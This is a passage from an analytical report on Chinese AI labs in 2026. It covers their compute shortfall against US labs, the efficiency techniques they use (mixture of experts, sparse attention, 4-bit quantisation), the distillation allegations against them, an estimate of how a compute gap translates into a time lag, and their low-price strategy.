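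It does fit another part of the transcript, in which Liang told investors in May 2026 that DeepSeek would receive large batches of machines over the following months, nearly all of them with Nvidia chips. Legal H200 shipments were minimal at the time, so it isn't clear where those chips would come from. They could be older chips already in China or the weaker models that Washington had allowed, so the purchases don't prove that DeepSeek broke any rules.

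China generates about twice as much electricity as the US, and some analysts expect this to make up for its weaker chips. Qian agrees that cheap power makes inefficient chips more affordable to run, but she points out that China lacks the chips and memory its data centres would need to use the extra power.

### How large is the gap?

Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and that OpenAI spent even more. Anthropic is one of the richest American labs, while MiniMax and Zhipu are fairly small, so the comparison exaggerates the gap between the two countries' AI industries, though it is fair for judging whether Zhipu can catch Anthropic.

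Lin Junyang of Alibaba said at the AGI-Next summit that total American compute might be 10 to 100 times China's, according to ChinaTalk's translation of the transcript. This was a rough, off-the-cuff estimate, but Lin worked for one of the Chinese companies with the most chips, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the gap.

Capital spending shows a similar gap. ByteDance reportedly planned to spend 160 billion yuan in 2026. Alibaba has promised an average of 127 billion yuan a year over three years and has said it will spend more. Together that is about $42 billion a year. Tom's Hardware put the combined 2026 plans of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta at about $725 billion after their first-quarter results, or 17 times as much. Even if Tencent spent as much as ByteDance, the three Chinese companies together would spend less than a tenth of the American total.

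These totals include buildings and equipment unrelated to AI, so they are only a rough guide to computing power. A dollar also buys less computing power in China. Epoch assumes that an Ascend 950DT costs about $20,000 and that Nvidia's B300, the processor in the GB300, costs about $40,000. At those prices, the B300 provides 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar. For work that depends mostly on moving data through memory, the two chips are about equally good value.

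### Checking Liang's figures

Liang reportedly told investors that DeepSeek has about one-twentieth of the compute available to its American rivals. The figure isn't in his long opening talk to them, but other numbers he gave there make it believable. In *梁文锋四小时投资者交流会实录全文*, he says that DeepSeek has the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous month or two. He thinks the largest American models use about 800 billion parameters per token and that training one would take 50,000 GB300s.

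A GB300 does roughly five times as much arithmetic as an Ascend 950, which does about half as much as an H100. That would make 50,000 GB300s equivalent to about 125,000 H100s. DeepSeek had about a sixth of what it would need for the training run alone, even if it used none for research or customers. One-twentieth of a leading laboratory's total supply is plausible on these numbers and falls within Lin's range.

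Liang's guess about American models is harder to check, because their developers don't publish such details. He also said that the largest Chinese models used only tens of billions of parameters per token. That was out of date within two months, when Moonshot released Kimi K3, which uses 104 billion. If he is right about American models, they would still use nearly eight times as many as Kimi K3.

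He described the difference between Huawei and Nvidia as "four times plus two years", meaning that four Ascend 950s can do the work of one GB300 and Huawei's system arrives about two years after Nvidia's comparable one. He said the Huawei system could do every task the GB300 could and that he would accept paying two or even three times as much for it.

Cunningham tested the four-to-one claim and found that it holds for serving customers. Writing an answer depends heavily on memory speed, where Huawei is less far behind, and one GB300 produces about as much text as three 950DTs. For training, which depends more on arithmetic and constant communication between chips, Cunningham estimates that one GB300 does the work of eight to ten Ascends.

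Liang said that 200,000 Ascend 950s could replace the 50,000 GB300s in a run of that size, which assumes that the four-to-one ratio applies to training. At Cunningham's ratio, Liang would need 400,000 to 500,000, more than all the 950DTs that Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026. Huawei had allotted DeepSeek about 16,000 cards. Cunningham thinks these could serve DeepSeek's current customers and handle much of its post-training, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results.

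Liang's statements about money are less consistent. Early in the talk he says neither money nor resources are a problem. Later he says even all 50 billion yuan from DeepSeek's funding round wouldn't pay for a model as large as the largest American ones. But at Epoch's price, 50,000 B300s would cost about $2 billion, or 14 billion yuan, before servers, networking and whatever extra a Chinese buyer has to pay. DeepSeek could probably afford to train one such model if someone would sell it the chips. Liang more or less concedes this when he says DeepSeek could force such a run through but couldn't do enough research beforehand to make it worthwhile.

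He worried mainly that he wouldn't be able to spend the money. He said he ideally wanted to turn all of it into chips within six months, and that his purchasing department would have done superbly if it spent 20 billion yuan by the end of the year. For DeepSeek in 2026, at least, the chip shortage was a tighter limit than money.

### What companies do differently when chips are scarce

Lin said that OpenAI and other American companies put a huge share of their compute into research on the next generation, while meeting delivery commitments used up most of Alibaba's. The gap in research compute is therefore larger than the gap in total compute. If an American company has ten times the compute of a Chinese company and uses half of it for research, while the Chinese company can use only a fifth, the American company has 25 times as much compute for research.

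Some Chinese companies have compute left for research after serving customers. Epoch AI found that MiniMax and Zhipu, like American labs, use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs. But both companies have far fewer customers than Alibaba's cloud business.

With fewer experiments to run, researchers also get less practice. Liang thinks Chinese researchers are as talented as American ones, and that any difference in skill comes from having had less compute to practise with. Qian says the compute shortage also makes it harder to recruit Chinese researchers who work in the US, because they would be less free to test new ideas. Lower pay is another problem, although estimates of the gap vary. Qian estimates that salaries at Chinese laboratories are about an eighth of those at American ones. Epoch's comparison of early-career researchers found that OpenAI and Anthropic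 pay about twice as much as DeepSeek after adjusting for living costs.

Scarcity should also make companies cautious, since a failed experiment uses up chips that safer work could have used. Yao Shunyu of Tencent told the same summit that people in China prefer problems that someone has already shown to be solvable. They will take on pretraining, the first and most general stage of training, because they are confident they can work it out within months. Far fewer want to explore long-term memory or continual learning, where nobody knows whether an approach will succeed.

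Yao attributes this more to a shortage of people willing to take big risks than to chips. He also named chipmaking machines and software as bottlenecks, along with Chinese businesses' reluctance to pay for software, but considered them less important. DeepSeek's example partly supports his view, since it had little compute in 2025 and still gave its researchers about half their time for their own projects. A company can think about risky ideas without many chips, though it may struggle to test them at full scale.

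Lack of money may explain why DeepSeek fell behind on training data, but by Liang's account it no longer holds the company back. American laboratories pay specialists to label data. Liang told investors that DeepSeek couldn't afford to do this on the same scale, because expert labelling costs as much in China as in the US, so half of its core researchers were doing the work themselves. But when another investor asked whether the new funding would help, he said that DeepSeek already had enough money to expand as fast as possible and that the bottleneck was time. American companies had started earlier, and he expected Chinese ones to have largely solved the problem within a year.

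### The companies that gave up

01.AI and Baichuan are the clearest cases of companies that stopped competing at the frontier because they couldn't afford it. Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China, founded 01.AI in 2023, and it soon had a well-regarded series of models called Yi. When it released another flagship model, Yi-Lightning, in October 2024, Lee said the company would not give up pretraining. Its retreat became known around the turn of 2025, when it set up a joint laboratory with Alibaba's cloud business and many of its model-training staff moved to Alibaba. Lee argued that only the largest companies could keep paying for the biggest models. 01.AI now builds business software on other companies' models, including DeepSeek's.

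Wang Xiaochuan, who built the search engine Sogou, founded Baichuan. The company released general-purpose models rapidly in 2023, then narrowed its work to medicine. Its 2025 medical model, M2, is adapted from one of Alibaba's Qwen models, so Alibaba had already paid for the most expensive part of the training.

Both companies had wanted to compete at the frontier, and both found that they could get a good base model free from a richer company. This supports the constraint explanation, but American export controls weren't the only constraint, because a start-up with little revenue would have struggled to match Alibaba's spending in any country. DeepSeek and Moonshot faced the same controls and carried on because a hedge fund financed DeepSeek and outside investors backed Moonshot.

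### Would more chips change the strategy?

Chips aren't all that matters, because the Chinese companies with the most chips don't consistently have the best models. Liang told investors that Huawei had allotted the big internet companies well over 100,000 cards and DeepSeek 16,000. Yet the highest-scoring Chinese model that summer came from Moonshot, and DeepSeek's best model was less than two points behind Alibaba's on Epoch's index. Meituan used three times as many Chinese chips for LongCat as Huawei had given DeepSeek, but LongCat was worse than DeepSeek's model.

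The platforms have also spent money on things other than models. Alibaba spent 3 billion yuan on Lunar New Year giveaways, enough to pay for more than 20,000 Ascend 950DTs at the price Epoch assumes. Huawei rations those chips, so Alibaba probably couldn't have bought that many, and the giveaway doesn't prove that it preferred gaining chatbot users to buying chips. Tencent's and Baidu's priorities are easier to judge because their leaders said in 2023 and 2024 that being first didn't matter much, or that models were worthless without applications, and neither company blamed a lack of chips.

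Lin's complaint about delivery can also support either side. Alibaba has too few chips to both serve its customers and do all the research its scientists would like. But its managers chose to put customers first, and they might do the same with twice as many chips.

Liang says he would do the opposite. He told investors that only a lack of compute stops DeepSeek from training larger models, and that the company sizes each model according to how much training its compute allows. When people in Silicon Valley said that making models bigger had stopped producing gains, he thought Chinese companies were still a long way from facing that question, because they had never trained a model large enough to find out. He also expected demand to limit business sales before compute did. If that is right, extra chips would be more useful to DeepSeek for research than for serving customers.

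He had reasons to say this to people who were about to give him money for chips. But the plan he described was fairly modest. DeepSeek would first finish its many remaining experiments on models that use tens of billions of parameters per token. With more chips, it would move up to about 150 billion, and later perhaps 250 billion. Even 250 billion is less than a third of the size he attributes to the largest American models, and he wasn't yet considering competing with the Americans at that size.

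## How do Chinese labs get strong models from less compute?

Chinese labs build models that need less computation and memory per token, and they learn a lot from stronger competitors. Epoch AI thinks these methods can shrink a compute gap by a factor of several, but probably can't close a tenfold one. Most of the engineering is public because DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu publish technical reports. Learning from competitors is more controversial because American companies accuse Chinese ones of training on American models' answers without permission.

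### Mixture of experts

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. In each layer, one part (attention) relates the token to the rest of the text, and a second part, which holds most of the parameters, processes the token by itself. In a mixture of experts, developers split this second part into many small networks, called experts, and run only a few of them for each token.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report on its V4 models, describes how this works in practice. V4-Pro has 61 layers, each with 384 experts and one shared expert that processes every token. In most layers, a token goes through three steps:

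1. A small component called the router gives each of the 384 experts a score for that token.
2. The six experts with the highest scores process the token, as does the shared expert.
3. The layer combines their results and passes them to the next layer, where another router makes a new choice.

The experts hold about 97% of V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters, going by the sizes in the report. Each token uses only 49 billion parameters in total, which reduces the computation needed. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, which took about 10²⁵ operations by the rule of thumb that Cunningham applied to LongCat. Using every parameter for every token would have taken about 33 times as many. The true saving is smaller, because a model that did this would also be more capable.

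| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 4.6% |
| GLM-5 | 744 billion | 40 billion | 5.4% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |

American companies use the technique too, but perhaps less aggressively. The investment bank UBS estimates that some US models activate 15% to 30% of their parameters, according to TechNode. The leading American labs rarely publish such details, so the estimate is partly guesswork.

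Parameters that aren't used for a given token still improve the model's factual recall. On SimpleQA Verified, which tests this, the base version of DeepSeek's V4-Pro scored 55.2, while that of the much smaller V4-Flash scored 30.1. The gap was much smaller on reasoning tasks when DeepSeek let the finished V4-Flash think for longer.

All the experts have to be in memory because any token might need any of them. The largest models therefore need many chips, which must constantly exchange data. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) recommends running the model, which picks 16 of its 896 experts, on at least 64 linked chips. DeepSeek reduced the time chips spend waiting for data by sending data for one group of experts while the chips worked on another. It reports that this made its models run 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast on ordinary workloads, and it tested the method on Nvidia and Huawei chips.

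Training can also become unstable. DeepSeek's error rate sometimes jumped, and the company traced the jumps to extreme values in the expert layers, which the routers seemed to make worse. After each jump, DeepSeek temporarily had the routers choose experts using a slightly older copy of the parameters. This slowed training by about 20% while in use. It worked, though DeepSeek admits that it doesn't fully understand why.

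### Sparse attention

A standard model compares each token with every earlier token, so a text ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many comparisons. The model also keeps a record of the earlier tokens, called the key-value cache, in fast memory. Coding agents work through very long texts, so they need much more computation and memory.

DeepSeek V4 alternates between two kinds of attention layer. The first kind is sparse, meaning that each token consults only a selected part of the text:

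1. The layer merges the records of every four tokens into one entry, so a million tokens leave about 250,000 entries.
2. A cheap component called the indexer scores each entry's relevance to the current token.
3. The layer runs full attention on only the 1,024 best entries in V4-Pro, plus the latest 128 tokens in their original form.

The second kind of layer merges each group of 128 tokens into one entry and uses all of the roughly 7,800 resulting entries. This provides a rough view of the whole text, while the sparse layers pick out details.

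With a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 27% as much arithmetic per token as the company's previous model, V3.2, even though it has more active parameters. Its cache is a tenth the size of V3.2's, which is especially useful in China because high-bandwidth memory is scarce there. A million tokens is the most V4 accepts, and the savings on a short question are much smaller.

Zhipu, a domestic rival, adopted an earlier version of DeepSeek's method. DeepSeek had published the method, which saved Zhipu much of the development work. *GLM-5* (2026) estimates that the method cut the computation for attention by a factor of 1.5 to 2 on long texts. Zhipu used 20 billion tokens of extra training to add it to a nearly finished model, while DeepSeek had used 944 billion for V3.2.

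Zhipu also tested alternatives that use less compute on an older, smaller model, using a benchmark for finding facts in long texts. At 128,000 tokens, the original model scored 75.3. When Zhipu limited every second layer to nearby text, the score fell to 44.9 even after retraining. Choosing the layers more carefully raised it to 69.6. In a separate experiment on another model, DeepSeek's method lowered the score by only 0.35 points at that length.

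Zhipu slightly overstates the case when it calls DeepSeek's method "lossless by construction". When Zhipu compared two basic versions of GLM-5, the sparse one scored higher on one long-text test (86.0 against 79.7) and lower on another (63.0 against 66.3).

Moonshot's Kimi K3 instead relies mostly on linear attention, which keeps a running summary of fixed size rather than a record of every token. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) examined the model's published settings and found that 69 of its 93 layers use linear attention and the other 24 use full attention. Zhipu lost accuracy when it tried linear attention, but it was converting an existing model, so its results don't show how well the approach works in a model designed for it.

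DeepSeek went further in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), which describes a model in two halves. Most tokens in a prompt skip much of the second half. The model uses 8 billion parameters per token when it reads and 16 billion when it writes, which suits agents because they typically read far more than they write.

### Low-precision numbers

A model's parameters are numbers, and quantisation stores them at lower precision, using fewer bits for each, so they take up less space. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would need 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits (two bytes) each, but about 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits.

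A 4-bit number can have only 16 different values, so rounding a finished model this coarsely may damage it. DeepSeek and Moonshot both use a format in which each block of 32 numbers shares a scaling factor, so the 16 values can cover a narrow range in one block and a wide range in another. They also get the model used to rounding during the later stages of training. DeepSeek does it like this:

1. It keeps a precise 32-bit copy of the parameters.
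2. It rounds them to 4 bits and runs the model with the rounded numbers.
3. It uses the resulting errors to correct the precise copy, then repeats the process.

The model learns parameters that still work after rounding, and DeepSeek then serves the 4-bit version to customers. DeepSeek rounds only the experts and part of the indexer to 4 bits, but the experts make up nearly all of the model.

The main benefit of 4-bit parameters today is that they load from memory faster than 8-bit ones, so the model can write faster. DeepSeek notes that current chips do the arithmetic no faster with 4-bit parameters, though it thinks future chips could do it a third more efficiently.

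### How cheap is the training?

Moonshot estimates that its new architecture, data and training methods together made Kimi K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2, released a year earlier. That estimate is believable and fairly modest. UBS goes further, saying that leading Chinese models may cost about a tenth as much to train as comparable foreign ones, according to TechNode. UBS also says leading Chinese providers keep their chips more than 70% busy, against an industry norm of 40% to 50%, and have cheaper electricity and data centres.

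Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI's o1 took about ten times as many operations to train as DeepSeek's R1, about 4 × 10²⁵ compared with 4 × 10²⁴. But it calls the o1 figure speculative, because it had to guess which model OpenAI had started from, and it thinks many claims about R1's low cost are overstated.

Such comparisons can also mislead because the Chinese model usually comes out later. If methods everywhere become three times as compute-efficient each year, a model released six months after its rival should need about 40% less compute to match it, even if its developer is no better than anyone else.

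The final training run is also only a small part of the total cost. Liang reportedly said DeepSeek had about 20,000 Nvidia chips. If they are comparable to H100s and run at 30% of their rated 8-bit speed, they could do V4-Pro's main training run in about nine days. Developing V4 took longer than that. Most of the compute at companies like this goes to experiments, so a low figure for the final run is a poor guide to what it would cost a newcomer to build the same model.

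### Three ways to make up for missing compute

Epoch AI considers three ways a lab with less compute could keep up with the leaders: inventing better methods faster than they do, copying their innovations, or training on the outputs of their models. For each one, Epoch asks whether it helps the lab with less compute more than it helps the leaders, because the gap stays the same if both become three times as efficient.

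Epoch suspects that labs with more compute have an advantage in inventing new methods. Researchers need compute to test ideas, and some inventions, such as the Transformer (the design behind almost all language models), save more compute at larger scale. Most of the biggest advances, including the Transformer and reasoning models, came from Google and OpenAI. But DeepSeek has also invented important methods, and a lab with small training runs loses less when a risky idea fails.

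Researchers can copy another lab's advances quickly. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its unveiling and before DeepMind had published the details. The copy scored 80.3% on a standard accuracy measure, against 90.2% for the original, and used roughly half as much compute. Several labs likewise built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1.

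But a copier still has to work out what the leader did and then train a new model, which takes perhaps three months, and the leader keeps improving in the meantime. Leaders can copy too, especially from companies that publish as much as DeepSeek does. Zhipu's use of sparse attention shows how quickly a published method can spread, and American labs are free to use it too.

Epoch finds the third method, distillation (training on a stronger model's outputs), the most promising for a lab with less compute. It thinks distillation could make training several times more efficient, but calls the evidence patchy. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, though distillation was one of several techniques its developers used. OpenAI's mini models are probably several times smaller than the models they were distilled from, yet people preferred GPT-5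 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time.

Epoch concludes that all three together probably don't make up for a tenfold gap in compute. It doesn't rule this out, particularly if someone makes another advance as large as reasoning models. I would put most weight on its point about asymmetry, since sparse attention and 4-bit parameters are just as useful to a company with ten times the chips.

### What distillation can do

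Strictly, distillation means training a student model to match the probabilities a teacher model assigns to every possible next token. Outsiders usually see only the teacher's finished text, so they train on that instead. People now call both methods distillation.

Companies routinely distil their own models. For V4, DeepSeek trained more than ten specialist models in subjects such as mathematics and coding. It then had a single student model write its own answers, and adjusted the student's probabilities towards those of the relevant specialist. This produced one model with most of the specialists' skills.

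DeepSeek also tested how much a small model can learn from a large one. It trained several of Alibaba's Qwen models on about 800,000 examples from R1, or roughly 4 billion tokens. The table below shows their scores on competition mathematics (AIME and MATH) and graduate-level science (GPQA), using figures that Epoch AI collected.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
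| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Distillation evidently transfers some skills much more easily than others. The 7-billion-parameter model comes within five points of its teacher on MATH but is 22 points behind on GPQA, so looking only at MATH would understate how much size matters. The smallest model's GPQA score isn't far above the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. Epoch would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad abilities.

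A lab that distils still needs reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own trial and error. Nathan Lambert, a researcher whom Epoch cites, points out that strong reasoning across many kinds of task usually requires this on a large scale. The teacher model's answers give the student model examples of success, but the student will make different mistakes and needs practice in recovering from them.

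Labs can't use distillation to avoid the chip shortage altogether, because the other training they describe in their own reports also takes compute. Zhipu put GLM-5 through three rounds of reinforcement learning, for reasoning, agent tasks and general use. *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot's technical report, also describes reinforcement learning for general, agent and coding work. DeepSeek runs hundreds of thousands of simulated computers at once so its models can practise using tools.

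### The allegations against Chinese companies

OpenAI said in early 2025 that it was reviewing evidence that DeepSeek had improperly distilled its models. On 12 February 2026 it wrote to a US House committee, saying DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American labs, as reported in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*.

Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of violating its terms of service and regional restrictions through more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying* gave the alleged number for each company. Lambert suggests an exchange might contain about 10,000 tokens, which can be used to estimate roughly how much text each company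 would have obtained.

| Company | Alleged exchanges | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 billion |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 billion |

If these figures are right, the accusation is much more serious for MiniMax than for DeepSeek. DeepSeek's share is less than half the amount of text it used to train the Qwen models, and tiny compared with the 33 trillion tokens used to train V4-Pro. Lambert thinks around 100 billion tokens could meaningfully improve the later stages of a model's training, and MiniMax allegedly obtained more than that. However, the DeepSeek figure covers only what Anthropic detected on Claude, so it can't be used to judge OpenAI's complaint.

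In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign it had seen. On 8 September, US agencies including the National Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that Anthropic has separately blamed seven Chinese labs, and that neither disclosure measures how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole. At the end of September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

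The accused companies have said little in public. DeepSeek had not commented on OpenAI's claims when Liu (2026) covered them in February in *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* Alibaba had not replied to the state-run Global Times when it published its article on the June accusation. That article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), quotes Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who says that distillation is common across the industry and that Anthropic is trying to "kick away the ladder" behind it.

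The Chinese government has responded similarly. Foreign ministry official Liu Bin said that some countries' excessive emphasis on distillation is wrong and unproductive, according to a Bloomberg report cited in vc.ru's *Китай «отмахнулся» от обвинений в незаконной дистилляции ИИ-моделей* (2026).

Tian is right that the technique is common, and Anthropic itself calls it "widely used and legitimate". But Anthropic objects to competitors using Claude in violation of its terms, which Tian's argument doesn't address. Critics have a better point when they note that American labs face many accusations of training on other people's work without permission. Those accusations make the American companies less sympathetic, but they don't show that the companies' claims are false.

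Outsiders can't easily check the claims, because they rest largely on the American companies' own records. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, since it has long supported export controls and, as Liu reported, argued that its findings strengthen the case for them. Some analysts have looked for independent evidence by comparing the words and phrases that different models overuse. The results could mean DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to those of Google's Gemini, but Epoch isn't sure how much to conclude from them.

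Some distillation of American models seems very likely, given how many separate organisations allege it and how useful it would be. Brookings says it only partly explains the quality of Chinese models, because distillation has limits and American AI leaders accept that the innovations in the Chinese labs' reports are genuine. That seems right, since training on Claude's answers wouldn't give Moonshot a stable way to train 2.8 trillion parameters or DeepSeek a way to shrink its cache to a tenth of the size.

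### From a compute gap to a time gap

How far behind should a company with a tenth of the compute be? The answer depends on how fast the frontier is moving. Suppose that the leader's physical compute grows 5-fold a year and that better methods make each unit of it 3 times as productive. Its effective compute then grows 15-fold a year. Suppose also that a follower grows equally fast but always has G times less effective compute. The follower reaches the leader's current level after L years, where

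15ᴸ = G, so L = ln G / ln 15.

For a 10-fold gap, the lag L is 2.30 / 2.71, or 0.85 years (about 10 months). If better methods or distillation give the follower a 3-fold advantage, the effective gap shrinks to about 3.3-fold and the lag to about 5 months. A large gap in compute thus produces a fairly short lag, because the frontier advances so quickly.

The growth rates are assumptions, and the size of the gap is uncertain too. Liang reportedly put DeepSeek's disadvantage at 20-fold. The table shows how the expected lag changes with the growth rates and the size of the gap.

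| Yearly growth in effective compute | 3.3-fold gap | 10-fold gap | 20-fold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-fold (4 × 2) | 6.9 months | 13.3 months | 17.3 months |
| 15-fold (5 × 3) | 5.3 months | 10.2 months | 13.3 months |
| 30-fold (5 × 6) | 4.2 months | 8.1 months | 10.6 months |

Moonshot's claim of a 2.5-fold improvement in a year somewhat supports the 3-fold figure for methods, but it covers only one company and two models.

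The formula can also be used to estimate the effective compute gap from the measured lag. At 15-fold annual growth, a lag of four to seven months implies an effective gap of 2.5-fold to 5-fold. If the physical gap was 10-fold, Chinese companies made each unit of compute two to four times as productive as the leaders did, through better engineering, distillation or both. This agrees well with Epoch's guess that distillation narrows the gap several-fold, but it isn't independent proof, because a different growth rate or a smaller physical gap would change the result.

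The calculation makes several other simplifying assumptions:

- **Capability depends only on effective compute.** In reality, data and the choice of what to train for also matter.
- **The gap in training is the same as the gap in total compute.** A company could narrow the training gap by putting a larger share of its chips into one big model, though it would have fewer left for experiments and customers.
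- **The follower keeps pace.** If its chips grew 4-fold a year while the leader's grew 5-fold, the gap would widen by a quarter each year and add about a month to the lag.
- **Progress is smooth.** In reality, a single release such as Kimi K3 can change the measured lag overnight.

If the follower also adopts each new method six months late, it loses a factor of about 1.7 in efficiency. A 10-fold gap then becomes a 17-fold one, and the lag grows from 10 months to more than 12. Copying faster reduces this loss, but it can't close the original gap.

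### Can a follower get ahead?

A lab with a tenth of the leader's compute would need methods that use compute ten times as efficiently to match it. If methods improve 3-fold a year, the lab would have to get about two years ahead of the leader in research and stay there. Nobody has shown that any Chinese company has such a lead, and the companies don't claim one in their own reports. DeepSeek estimated that V4-Pro's reasoning was about 3 to 6 months behind the best models, and Moonshot AI said that Kimi K3 still trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

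A lab can't gain that lead by copying, since it needs someone ahead to copy. Distillation has a similar limit, and the leaders can make it less useful by keeping their best models to themselves or offering them only to selected customers. A lab can surpass its teacher model by adding its own reinforcement learning, but it would then be competing with richer labs on experiments and practice runs, which take a lot of compute.

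Epoch AI considers invention the only one of the three methods that could put a follower ahead. A lab five months behind would need a smaller breakthrough to overtake the leader than a lab a year behind, but it would also have to keep the breakthrough secret for a while. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu mostly publish their methods, so a rival with more chips can apply the same ideas.

A lab that trails overall can more easily lead in a narrow area, such as processing very long texts efficiently. DeepSeek reports that V4-Pro beat Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on academic tests with a million tokens of text, though it trailed Gemini in general knowledge. Scarce memory gave DeepSeek a strong reason to work on processing long texts efficiently.

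## Why do Chinese companies sell cheap and publish their weights?

Chinese companies sell cheap partly because their models cost less to run. They also have little choice, because they face many rivals at home and Chinese businesses won't pay much for software. Publishing the weights wins them users abroad who would never send their data to a Chinese server, but it also lets other companies make money from their models. By late 2026 Alibaba was keeping its best model closed, and Beijing had drafted export rules that favour selling access to a model over giving foreigners the model itself.

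### Costs and margins

UBS estimates that Chinese companies often charge 10% to 20% of foreign prices for access to their models and can still keep gross margins of 20% to 40%, according to TechNode. Gross margin is the share of the price left after the direct costs of the service, such as chips and electricity, but before the costs of research and training the next model.

These estimates give a rough idea of running costs. If an American company charges $10 for some amount of work, a Chinese company would charge $1 to $2 and spend $0.60 to $1.60 running the model. If the American company has a gross margin of 60%, the same work costs it $4, so the Chinese company's running costs would be 15% to 40% of the American company's. In proportional terms, lower costs would then explain most of the price gap, and thinner margins the rest. But the 60% is an assumption, and the two models may not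 be equally good.

If UBS is right, the leading Chinese companies don't lose money on each request, and they could keep charging these prices as long as someone else pays for their research. But they can't cut prices much further, because a company with a 30% margin would be selling at cost after a 30% cut.

The savings come mostly from efficient model designs and fuller use of chips. Research is also cheaper, with AI engineers in China earning about 402,000 yuan ($57,000) a year, according to *China isn't trying to beat the U.S. at AI* (Ngai and Leung, 2026). In Momentum Works' version of the unconfirmed transcript of his May meeting with investors, Liang Wenfeng says that American companies never learned to control costs because they didn't have to, and that this may give Chinese companies a lasting advantage.

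### The price war at home

Rob Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, told the Los Angeles Times that China's AI providers are "trapped in a brutal price war" and put market share ahead of profit. He said ByteDance had offered a 99% discount to market rates. ByteDance can afford this because of its advertising income, but its smaller rivals have to use investors' money to respond.

DeepSeek also uses low prices to attract customers. When it released V4 in April 2026, its promotional price was a small fraction of what North American companies charged, according to MERICS's *China's AI competition strategy*.

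Liang doesn't expect anyone to make large profits from models. He told investors that a very high margin would be abnormal and that a company should earn "a reasonable profit", though he gave no figure. He argued that so many companies build models that they can differ only in how early they reach a given capability and how much they spend to reach it. Those that control their costs will earn a bit more than the others. He thought companies had entered the market because they believed margins were high, and that some would leave when they learned they weren't.

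His argument applies especially to companies behind the frontier. The only company with a certain capability can charge as much as its customers will pay, but only until four or five others have it too. Several Chinese companies usually reach each level of capability within a few months of one another, so none of them can charge a high price for long.

### Why Chinese customers pay little

Employers buy AI mainly to save office workers' time, so what they will pay depends on wages. An assistant that saves a tenth of a worker's time is worth up to $8,000 a year if the worker earns $80,000, but only up to $2,000 if the worker earns $20,000. The assistant takes the same number of chips to run in both cases. Jun Xu, an investor whom Ngai and Leung quote, says that China's AI problem "isn't chips or models or supply" but demand, since customers there buy less and pay lower prices than in rich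 countries.

Chinese companies also tend to write their own software instead of buying it. Ngai and Leung estimate that China's software market is about a quarter the size of America's $237 billion market. They add that state-owned enterprises value having many employees and resist automation, which removes another group of potential customers.

The government makes up some of the difference. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper by a policy analyst at the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, reports that Beijing subsidises access to models and the purchase of licences because users are reluctant to pay. These subsidies are for using existing models, so they reward wide adoption more than research.

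Weak demand at home pushes companies to sell abroad. Cindy Chow, who runs an Alibaba fund for entrepreneurs in Hong Kong, told Ngai and Leung that every Chinese AI start-up plans for international sales from its first day, usually starting with Southeast Asia. Foreign customers can pay more, but many don't want a Chinese company to handle their data.

### The price of a finished task

The price per token can be misleading, because one model may use far more tokens than another on the same job. The gap between Chinese and American prices also depends a lot on the models compared.

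| Comparison | Chinese price | American price | Chinese price as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.2, per million tokens (input and output combined), January 2026 | $1.20 | $4.81 | 25% |
| GLM-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, per million output tokens, August 2026 | $4.40 | $10 | 44% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Fable 5, per complex task, summer 2026 | $0.03 | $3.15 | 1% |

Luong's comparison of Kimi K2.5 with GPT-5.2 is the fairest of the three because Artificial Analysis gave both models the same score. Kimi K2.5 cost a quarter as much. The figures The Business Times reported for GLM-5.2 show a much smaller discount than UBS's range. If GLM-5.2 used more than 2.3 times as many output tokens as Sonnet 5, it would lose its price advantage on output.

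Artificial Analysis's third comparison covers the cost of a whole task, which is more useful to a customer than the price per token. But it compares Fable 5, the most capable model on general sale that summer, with V4 Flash, the small version of a model that was itself much less capable. Much of the 105-fold gap therefore comes from the large difference in size between the models, and only part of it from comparing a Chinese company with an American one.

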